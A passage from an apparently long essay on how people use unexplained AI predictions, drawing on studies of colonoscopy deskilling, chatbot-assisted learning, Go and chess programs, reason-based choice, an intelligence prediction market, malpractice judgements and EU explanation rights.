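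The appeal to a track record also limits what the other studies can show. On Goh and colleagues' form, doctors had to give findings about the patient, so one who wrote "GPT-4 suggests this and is usually right" would presumably have got no points for it, even if it was her best reason. A lower score would not by itself prove that a doctor had reasoned badly. In the trial with planted errors, the researchers altered the advice, so ChatGPT's usual record no longer applied to it. A doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis because of that record may have been reasonable but unlucky. She had less excuse for repeating an argument she could have checked against the case.

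The reply does not justify the false lesson that some people in Spitzer and colleagues' study learned, because a record of correct labels is a reason to believe the next label but not the explanation that comes with it. Someone who accepted each label because of the AI's record and ignored the explanations would have avoided the false lesson. The lenders who trusted the AI most may have made a similar mistake when they changed their beliefs about borrowers, since an AI can predict repayment well even if its bars don't show what makes people repay. The participant who put shorter posts first had her own record from the practice round. It was a good reason to keep using her rule on those posts, but no reason to think that she understood the algorithm or that the rule would work elsewhere.

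A doctor can therefore prescribe antibiotics because the prediction has a good record, provided that the record covers patients like this one and she gives it as her reason. But if he is no better after three days, the record shows only that he may be the one patient in ten for whom the prediction is wrong, and she needs some idea of what else could be making him ill.

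## Do people learn from predictions that come without reasons?

Suppose the software that predicts pneumonia breaks down after the doctor has used it for a year. She may now do worse than before she had it, because she has got used to looking at X-rays less carefully. Or she may do better, because she has compared hundreds of its predictions with the X-rays and learned to notice shadows that she used to miss. To find out which has happened, researchers have to test people without the software.

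### Colonoscopy without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen but gives no reasons. Four Polish clinics introduced such software at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the three months before the software was introduced with the three months after. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

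| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% suggests deskilling, the loss of a skill through reliance on a machine. But the study is observational, and patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software was introduced, so the mix of patients may have changed rather than the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists.

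The recorded differences between the groups explain little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to account for the drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, who have adenomas more often. However, the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of cases, and adjustment cannot account for unrecorded differences. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect how much they find.

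The rate with the software on is also hard to interpret. It was no higher than the doctors' unaided rate before the software arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive whether or not they were using the software, with the software making up about half of the loss. A comparison group of clinics that never received the software would have helped to separate these explanations. Sánchez searched for studies of doctors' skills after exposure to AI and found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

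*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial of 5,013 colonoscopies. Thirteen doctors worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

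| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Part of the less experienced doctors' gain remained, mostly because those who tended to find fewer polyps did few of the final colonoscopies. The rise almost disappears when each doctor's final rate is compared with their own first rate. These doctors had watched the software mark polyps in about 650 patients, but the trial did not detect any lasting learning. It could have missed a modest gain or loss, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

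Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have looked less carefully without forgetting anything. This seems plausible, since they had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. An earlier experiment, which both teams cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less when detection software was on.

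### Practising with a chatbot

Pupils can fail to learn a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

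One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group could also use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third used a version that gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions in its instructions.

| | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

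*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most pupils with the plain chatbot just asked for the answer, and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. They believed they had learned as much as the others. Pupils given hints believed they had done better in the exam than the textbook group, but they had not.

A chatbot usually shows its working when it answers a mathematics problem, so these pupils could have read the reasons. Giving people reasons evidently doesn't help if they only copy the result. But the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from the chatbot's mistakes, because the version with hints also had the right solutions. A present-day model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils would have even less reason to attempt the problems themselves. The experiment also covered only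 one school and a few weeks of material.

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, found a similar pattern over a longer period, using 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese pupils. After pupils adopted AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished homework 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The full loss in the entrance exams for high school and college appeared only after about two years. The study did not assign AI at random, so its estimates assume that pupils who adopted it would otherwise have followed the same trend as those who had not yet done so. This may be wrong if pupils turned to AI when they began to struggle.

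Adults can also learn less when they use AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic programming task. Those who had an AI assistant for the task scored 50% on average in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

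AI does not always have this effect, even without special safeguards. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had AI did better in an unaided test straight afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. In an earlier version of the paper, the gain was 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information.

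People may learn even more from an AI tutor that teachers have designed for learning. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which physics students learned more from such a tutor than from an active class. But these tutors explain things, so the result is evidence about learning from AI in general, not about learning from predictions that come without reasons.

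### Learning from a stronger player

Board games come closer to that case. A Go program recommends a move and estimates the chance of winning, but it doesn't explain either in words. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and professionals soon began to study with programs stronger than any person.

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and they rated a decision as better when the gap between the two was smaller. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that did not appear in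 earlier records, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

This evidence is also observational, and other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. Still, the players had to choose these moves themselves during their games, so they had retained something from the programs.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach such knowledge deliberately. They developed a way to extract concepts that seemed to go beyond what people knew from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They then found positions that illustrated each concept. Four top grandmasters attempted some of the positions, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then attempted others. All four improved. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than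 from practice at this kind of puzzle.

### Why some people learn and others don't

A Go player who studies with a program can choose a move before she looks at the program's. If the moves differ, she learns where her judgement may have gone wrong. She can then play her own move against the program to see how it replies, or shift one stone to see whether the recommendation changes, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The program never gives her a reason, but she can work one out from these experiments. Later she tries the idea in real games and finds out whether she wins.

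A doctor doing a colonoscopy has few of these opportunities. The mark may appear before she has made up her own mind, and she can't examine the same bowel again as if she hadn't seen the mark. A laboratory tells her whether a growth she removed was an adenoma, but she doesn't find out about growths that both she and the software missed. The pupils with the plain chatbot could have tried each problem first and then checked the working, but most did not.

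Some evidence suggests that this difference in use matters. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But the students chose how to use it, so keener students may have been more likely both to use it as a tutor and to remember the topic. Both kinds of use are common. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of science and technology students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

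None of these studies separately varied whether people attempted the problem first, could test the machine's answer or saw the result. Professional Go players also differ from Turkish schoolchildren in talent, motivation and years spent on one game, any of which might explain why the players learned more.

### Copying a move or understanding it

Go players could have improved without understanding the new moves. A professional who memorised a program's opening would score very well on Shin and colleagues' measure while the game followed that opening. A move that appears in no earlier recorded human game may also have been copied from a program. Memory stops helping once the opponent plays something unexpected, so one test would be to score only the moves made after the game has left every position the player could have studied.

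A researcher could also change the positions. Suppose AlphaZero gives up a knight because the enemy king then has no escape. The researcher prepares 20 new positions in which the idea works and 20 that look much the same, except that a pawn has moved and the king can get away. These invented results show two players whom an ordinary test would rate equally:

| | Gives up the knight where it works | Gives up the knight where it fails |
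|---|---|---|
| Player who copies the pattern | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Player who understands the idea | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Schut and colleagues showed that grandmasters could solve positions illustrating a concept, but a fuller test of understanding would include positions in which the concept misleads. Researchers could also ask each player for the opponent's best reply. Players' explanations alone are less reliable evidence, because a strong player may understand a move well but describe it badly.

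### If the machine is always there

Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way, and many of them would probably accept the trade. The same could be true of colonoscopy. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients on their own and 38% with software, and that using the software lowers their unaided rate to 24%. If it works on a share *s* of days, their overall rate in per cent is

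38*s* + 24(1 − *s*)

This is above 30 whenever *s* is more than 6/14, or about 43%, so software that worked nearly every day would be well worth having despite the lost skill.

The calculation assumes that the 38% lasts. If doctors also start to look less carefully when the software is on, and their rate with it falls to 29%, they do worse than before even if the software never breaks down. In the Polish clinics, the rate with the software on was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. That difference was not statistically significant, and the change in patients could explain it.

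People also need some skill of their own to notice when a working tool is wrong. Bastani and colleagues argue this about generative AI, because users can't easily predict which tasks it will fail at. The engineers who learned least about finding errors would presumably be worse at checking code an assistant wrote for them. Bastani and colleagues also cite advice from the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots should limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly safely when it fails.

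Direct evidence on what happens after years of constant use is scarce. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, though not AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They hadn't noticed the loss while the system was always available. If doctors are anything like the pupils in Turkey, a hospital can't rely on them to notice such a loss earlier. It would have to switch the software off from time to time and measure how they do without it.

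## How do people justify a decision that rests on an unexplained prediction?

Suppose the doctor thinks her patient's valve operation can wait. Then the software puts his risk of dying within the year at 31%, so she recommends the operation, and he dies during it. When his daughter asks why she recommended it, she could say that the software gave a high figure and has a good record. She would probably find it easier to say that the valve had narrowed, but it had already narrowed when she thought the operation could wait.

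### Choosing what one can justify

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) proposes that people facing a hard choice look for reasons to justify it to themselves and others, instead of working out how much each option is worth. It cites an experiment by Paul Slovic that used two gift packages. One contained $20 in cash and coupons worth $18. The other contained coupons worth $32, and participants named the amount of cash that would make it equally attractive, perhaps $10. A week later they had to choose between the packages. Since they had made the two equally attractive, their choices should have split about evenly, but 88% chose the package with more of whatever they considered more important, cash or coupons.

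In another experiment, 170 people read about two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every way. The other had a high income and was very close to the child, but travelled a lot and had minor health problems. When asked who should get custody, 64% chose the second parent, but when asked who should be denied it, 55% chose the same parent. Shafir and colleagues attribute this to the second parent offering better reasons for both decisions. The result now looks doubtful, because Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated eight problems of this type with 1,026 people in 2021 and found no consistent effect.

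The theory suggests that an opaque prediction may fail to persuade people because it doesn't give them a definite reason to act. According to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, someone may have one good reason to choose an option if an event happens and a different one if it doesn't, yet pass the option over when she doesn't know which is the case. A doctor might admit a patient if she knew he had an infection, and also if she knew he had a clot. If the software reports only a high risk, she may hesitate because she can't say what she is admitting him for.

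People seem to prefer easily defended choices more strongly when they have to answer to others. AcaWiki's *Choice Based on Reasons* summarises experiments by Itamar Simonson on the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular when a clearly worse one is added. The effect was stronger among people who expected others to evaluate them. So someone who needs to describe a patient's illness may ignore an unexplained prediction, while someone who needs protection from blame may follow it because "I did what the software recommended" is easy to say.

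### Reasons people make up afterwards

Looking for reasons can also change the decision. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students evaluated college courses, and those who analysed their reasons also made choices further from expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that are not the best.

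A doctor who has to write down her reasons might similarly give more weight to facts that are easy to name, such as the patient's age, and less to a prediction she can't explain. But jam is a matter of taste, so disagreeing with an expert about it is not clearly a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also accept that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons is not harmful in itself. They assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons. Where people's first judgements are poor, as with many forecasts, having to give reasons could help.

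People can also give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005 the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials they used a card trick to swap in the other photograph, and participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. Many explained their supposed choice, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

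A doctor who followed the software could therefore sincerely believe that the narrowed valve persuaded her. Shafir and colleagues warn that people asked to account for a choice sometimes give false explanations, so in their theory "reasons" means whatever influenced a decision, whether or not the person can name it.

However, Johansson and Hall's participants were making quick judgements about strangers' faces, with little at stake, so the experiment does not show that people usually invent their reasons for important decisions. A reason can also be good even if it played no part in the decision. If the narrowed valve makes the operation the better choice, it justifies the recommendation, even if the doctor changed her mind because of the software's figure.

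None of these experiments involved a machine's prediction. A direct test would give doctors the same patient's file with different predictions, chosen at random, and ask them to explain their advice. Suppose 30 of 100 doctors who see a risk of 15% recommend surgery, compared with 60 of 100 who see 31%. The higher figure accounts for about 30 of the 60 recommendations. If only ten of those 60 doctors mention the prediction, at least 20 must have left out something that changed their advice. The test would not show whether they hid the prediction's influence or failed to notice it, but offering some doctors anonymity might help to distinguish these explanations.

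### A report for the Israeli foreign minister

Intelligence analysts also have to give reasons, because they advise people who must defend decisions about war and peace. In early 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was mediating between Israel and Egypt. The CIA had warned that the consequences for the region would be dire if the talks failed, and Israeli military intelligence broadly agreed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical. Israeli intelligence had failed badly before the 1973 war, and he wanted his own assessment.

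Zvi Lanir, who ran a research centre in the ministry, designed one with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They described it three decades later in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. Graduate students interviewed 19 people, including intelligence analysts, academics and officials who were not working on the talks. Each interviewee estimated how likely 22 events that might worry an Israeli leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan, were to happen by the end of the year. They gave estimates for if the talks succeeded and if the talks failed, and said whether the way the talks failed mattered. They also had to summarise their reasoning.

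The report was under 2,000 words long and listed the average estimates for the 22 events, with a few sentences on the main arguments. The estimated probability of war was higher if the talks failed, but it was not high in either case. The ministry's director-general said of the figure for Syria, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference."

Lanir and Kahneman found this shocking, and simple arithmetic shows why. More than 2,300 Israeli soldiers had died in the 1973 war. If another war were as deadly, raising its probability by ten percentage points would add about 230 expected deaths on the Israeli side alone. By the threshold rule, any concession that removed the extra risk would be worth making if it did less than a tenth of the harm of a war.

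Allon called the probabilities "interesting", but said the report had been unusually helpful because a few of its judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think more deeply. He seems to have used it mainly to prompt his own thinking. This is one minister's polite response, recalled more than 30 years later, so it can't show how leaders in general use forecasts. Still, Kahneman lost much of his faith that leaders would use formal decision analysis, which combines probabilities with values to find the best choice.

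When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report, they noticed a flaw in the estimates. The interviewees thought the failure of the talks would make war more likely, but did not think it would raise the chance of regime change in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, even though a war would have endangered fragile regimes. Lanir and Kahneman conclude that the interviewees had judged whether failure would directly cause each event, which is an easier question than how probable the event would be if the talks failed.

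An example with invented numbers shows what they left out. Suppose the probability of war is 10% if the talks succeed and 20% if they fail, and a regime has a 40% chance of falling in a war and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability that it falls is then

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13% if the talks succeed

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 16% if they fail

The indirect effect is only three percentage points, which is easy to miss in a rough estimate, so the mistake may have mattered less for these regimes than Lanir and Kahneman suggest. Still, someone deciding what to concede needs to know about both direct and indirect effects. The interviewees' short causal arguments could have sounded convincing to a minister while leaving out part of what was at stake.

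### A market without reasons and reports full of them

From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network. Participants used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. If a share that pays 100 points when an event happens trades at 60, the price amounts to a forecast of a 60% chance. The price combines the opinions of everyone who traded, but doesn't show why they held those opinions. An official who relies on the price is in much the same position as the doctor with her 31%, although people made the forecast.

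Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared this market's forecasts with those in the agencies' usual analysis reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each written by several expert analysts and considered high quality. In the reports, the analysts explained what was driving events and gave their forecasts in words, such as "we cannot rule out" that one group will confront another. Five other experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The same questions were also posted on the market.

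On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened (counting an event as 100% if it happened and 0% if it did not), compared with 42 points for the reports. The market could draw on later information, because its questions were posted between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But the gap in accuracy was smaller when the delay was longer, and the market was still more accurate when readers allowed for recent events when interpreting the reports.

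The main objection is that the readers' own opinions could have influenced how they interpreted the reports, since each reader made a personal forecast before reading a report and judging what it implied. A 2019 commentary in the same journal reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between a reader's own forecasts and the ones the reader attributed to the reports. It also found that the readers' own forecasts were not significantly less accurate than the market's, although each reader worked alone. On this view, the study had mostly compared the market with five people attempting a difficult task of interpretation.

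Stastny and Lehner replied that some correlation is inevitable, because both sets of forecasts concern the same events. Two people who forecast the temperature in Toronto each month will agree that July is warmer than January, even if neither has influenced the other. The right baseline is therefore the correlation between a reader's own forecasts and other readers' interpretations. It averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. This suggests that readers' opinions did affect their interpretations, but much less than the figure of 0.52 implies.

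They also argued that a report has no accuracy apart from what its readers understand by it. This is reasonable for judging how well a report informs an official, but not for judging how well its writers can forecast. Readers could interpret the wording very differently. On 83 questions, at least two readers had interpreted the same report, and in 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. An official who cites such a report can offer plenty of reasons but may have no clear forecast for them to support.

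The reports may also have been useful for the analysis they contained. After reading them, the analysts revised their own forecasts. In 153 cases they moved towards the report's forecast, which made their own less accurate slightly more often than more accurate. In 37 cases they moved away from it, and 32 of those changes were improvements. One reader began at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Unlike a price alone, a report gives readers analysis to work from, and Stastny and Lehner conclude that readers could sometimes use it to reach a better conclusion than the report's.

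This is promising, but there were only 37 cases, and the reports may not be the only cause. Just before giving their final forecasts, the readers were asked to think about how recent events affected the report's conclusions, which could also have changed their minds.

Stastny and Lehner suggest using a market to forecast what will happen and a written report to explain why. Officials would then have an accurate forecast and an explanation, but the explanation might have little to do with the traders' reasons. Suppose the market gives a 70% chance of a coup and a report describes unrest in the army. An official might tell a committee that the chance is 70% because of the unrest, when the traders were thinking mostly about the president's illness. If the army then calms down, the official will wrongly expect the risk to fall.

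### Why officials did not use the market

The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but finished intelligence reports cited it only about twice a year. In Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, the researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. They counted how many interviewees mentioned each of five possible obstacles:

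| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate such forecasts are | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

Part of the bureaucratic politics was that no office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. One interviewee also thought that middle-ranking officials might fear a system that recorded when they were wrong. Another explained the lack of interest by saying that most important foreign policy decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. An analyst who had not known that the forecasts were valuable said he had thought the prediction market was a pastime for bored colleagues.

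Only two of the 25 interviewees gave answers that Samotin and colleagues counted under lack of transparency. One said that people who don't learn how a forecast was made can only take it on trust, and tend to give it little weight. The other mainly wanted a trusted office to produce the forecasts.

The 8% figure may understate how much missing explanations mattered. One person said officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them, which the market did not provide, but the researchers counted this answer under lack of interest. Their main question was also about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which invites answers about budgets and powerful supporters. When they asked what information should accompany a forecast, most interviewees wanted to know about the method. Others asked who had made the forecast, how accurate earlier forecasts had been, or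 what evidence supported it.

Most of these requests could be met without explaining a particular forecast. A description of how the market works and its track record would give an official a reason to believe the 70% forecast, but wouldn't explain why a coup was likely. Sixty per cent of the interviewees also supported requiring analysts to mention the market's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. Analysts would then have to justify ignoring an unexplained prediction as well as following one. Some of the other interviewees feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

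In *The Limits of Prediction*, Bobby W. (2019), an intelligence analyst, writes that many requests from policymakers amount to "tell me what is going to happen". He thinks analysts should be modest about such predictions and offer more of what they do well, such as explaining who the main actors are, what could change and which signs to watch for. He compares their work to writing a scouting report on the opposing team for a customer who wants to know the final score.

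The market's questions may also have been the wrong ones. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, mwstory, who worked on a large forecasting project, argues that the three main obstacles named in the interviews are an explanation that flatters forecasters. A market, mwstory says, needs narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea will test a missile that flies more than 900 miles by a certain date. Leaders want to know how worried they should be about North Korea and what to do about it. What to do is a causal question, so a more accurate forecast about the missile might be of little use.

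Samotin and colleagues finished their interviews in May 2022, before people widely used language models that can produce a forecast and a page of argument for it. Such a model could give officials the logic that the market lacked. There is little public evidence so far on how officials use these forecasts, or whether the written arguments change their decisions. The arguments alone would not create an office responsible for the forecasts or make the questions more relevant. They could also have the same problem as the report on the army, because a rationale that sounds right may not describe what produced the number. An official who repeated it to a committee would be giving a justification that neither she nor the committee could check against the model.

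### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Doctors can be sued over their treatment decisions. In 2021 the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for giving standard care, and also for following the AI. A doctor advised to give standard care was therefore judged more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice and giving standard care did not offer the same protection.

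In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. When no AI was involved, 56% of those who read about the brain bleed thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it. The pattern for the cancer was similar, with 64% blaming the radiologist when the AI had also missed it and 79% when the AI had found it.

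The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's answer changed how blameworthy the mistake looked. This is partly reasonable, because ignoring a warning can be careless. But a radiologist who rejects many false warnings will occasionally reject a correct one, and only that case will reach a court. When participants also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed fell from 73% to 49%. The share fell much less for the cancer.

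An opaque tool's track record can therefore help to justify rejecting its advice as well as following it. The participants in both experiments were members of the public who read short descriptions. They did not hear expert witnesses or discuss the case, as a jury would. If real jurors react similarly, though, doctors have a reason to follow a warning they believe is false. Under the threshold rule, if an unnecessary scan does a harm of 1 and a missed bleed a harm of 50, the scan is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. A radiologist who also counts a harm of 50 to herself from being sued over a missed bleed will order the scan at any chance above 1%. She will have a good justification on record for each scan, because the AI gave a warning, but some patients will have had a scan they were better off without.

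### Rights to an explanation

People can also demand reasons without suing for damages. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had judged her creditworthiness. European data protection law gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that right means in February 2025, in case C-203/22.

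The court held that the firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a way she can understand. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data about her would have led to a different result may be enough. If the firm claims that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs her interests against the firm's.

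An answer of this kind explains the score. Suppose the firm tells a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She can see what counted against her and check whether the firm has the right date. But, as with the nurse visits, she doesn't learn whether staying at one address makes people more likely to pay their bills, or whether the phone company was right to refuse her.

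Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or lending. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. A bank that followed an opaque score would at least have to tell her that it did. It is less clear whether the bank would also have to explain why the model gave her that score.

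Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may formally be unchanged. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may find it hard to rely on before the postponed rules take effect.

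## What difference does expertise make?

A doctor who has to justify overriding an AI can point to her expertise, but expertise can mean at least three things. Measured skill is how well someone does on a test of the task, such as reading X-rays whose correct readings are known. Experience is time spent training and working in the field. The third is the belief that one knows the field, which can make people confident whether or not they are right. These don't always go together. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps slightly more often than the experienced ones before the software was introduced, though the two groups' patients may have differed.

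Skill should help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. Believing they know the field makes people less willing to follow any prediction, right or wrong. Years of work in a field may increase both skill and this belief, so the overall effect of experience is hard to guess.

### Knowing more and doing worse

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave people a helpful rule for making judgements about baseball and measured their expertise with a questionnaire about the sport. The people who knew more used the rule less and made worse judgements as a result, according to *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022).

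A made-up example shows how knowledge can have this effect. Suppose the rule is right 70% of the time, while a keen fan on her own is right 60% of the time and someone who hardly follows baseball 50%. If the fan trusts her own judgement and the other person copies the rule, the fan is right 60% of the time and the other person 70%. The fan knows more about baseball, but she would gain from ignoring the rule only if her own judgement were right more than 70% of the time.

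A questionnaire measures what people know about baseball, which differs from how well they make a particular judgement or how highly they rate themselves. The national security professionals who gave little weight to advice in the experiments by Logg and colleagues counted as experts on another basis, their jobs.

### Wrong advice

Experts who resist advice should at least be harder to mislead. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in emergency or internal medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. The study mainly compared doctors by type of training, though it also recorded their years of experience.

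Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI in half of the experiment's versions and from an experienced radiologist in the other half. The doctors saw the advice before they had reached their own diagnoses.

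The first two rows of the table are averages calculated from the paper's other results.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | About 90% | About 75% |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected | About 50% | About 38% |
| Doctors who rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Doctors who rejected neither | 27.5% | 41.7% |

The radiologists accepted more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just less willing to accept advice. But they still accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The scoring may also overstate how well both groups did, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as a correct answer whatever the doctor suggested instead.

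Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who rejected neither of the two wrong diagnoses "susceptible", but two X-rays are too few to support that label. If every radiologist had an even chance of catching each mistake, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, which is close to what happened. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted who was susceptible, as one would expect if the differences were mostly luck.

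Radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to the other doctors' ratings. The label did not detectably change the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. An expert who says she distrusts AI may therefore follow it as much as anyone else.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. In its experiment, the supposed AI's first ten suggestions were all correct. Experience gave some protection against its later mistakes, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

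Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers did not compare these results with how the radiologists read mammograms without AI. We therefore can't tell how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway.

Wrong suggestions may do harm partly by changing where experts look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median radiologist detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that nothing was there. The radiologists also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their skill at recognising cancer.

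### Which radiologists gain from an AI?

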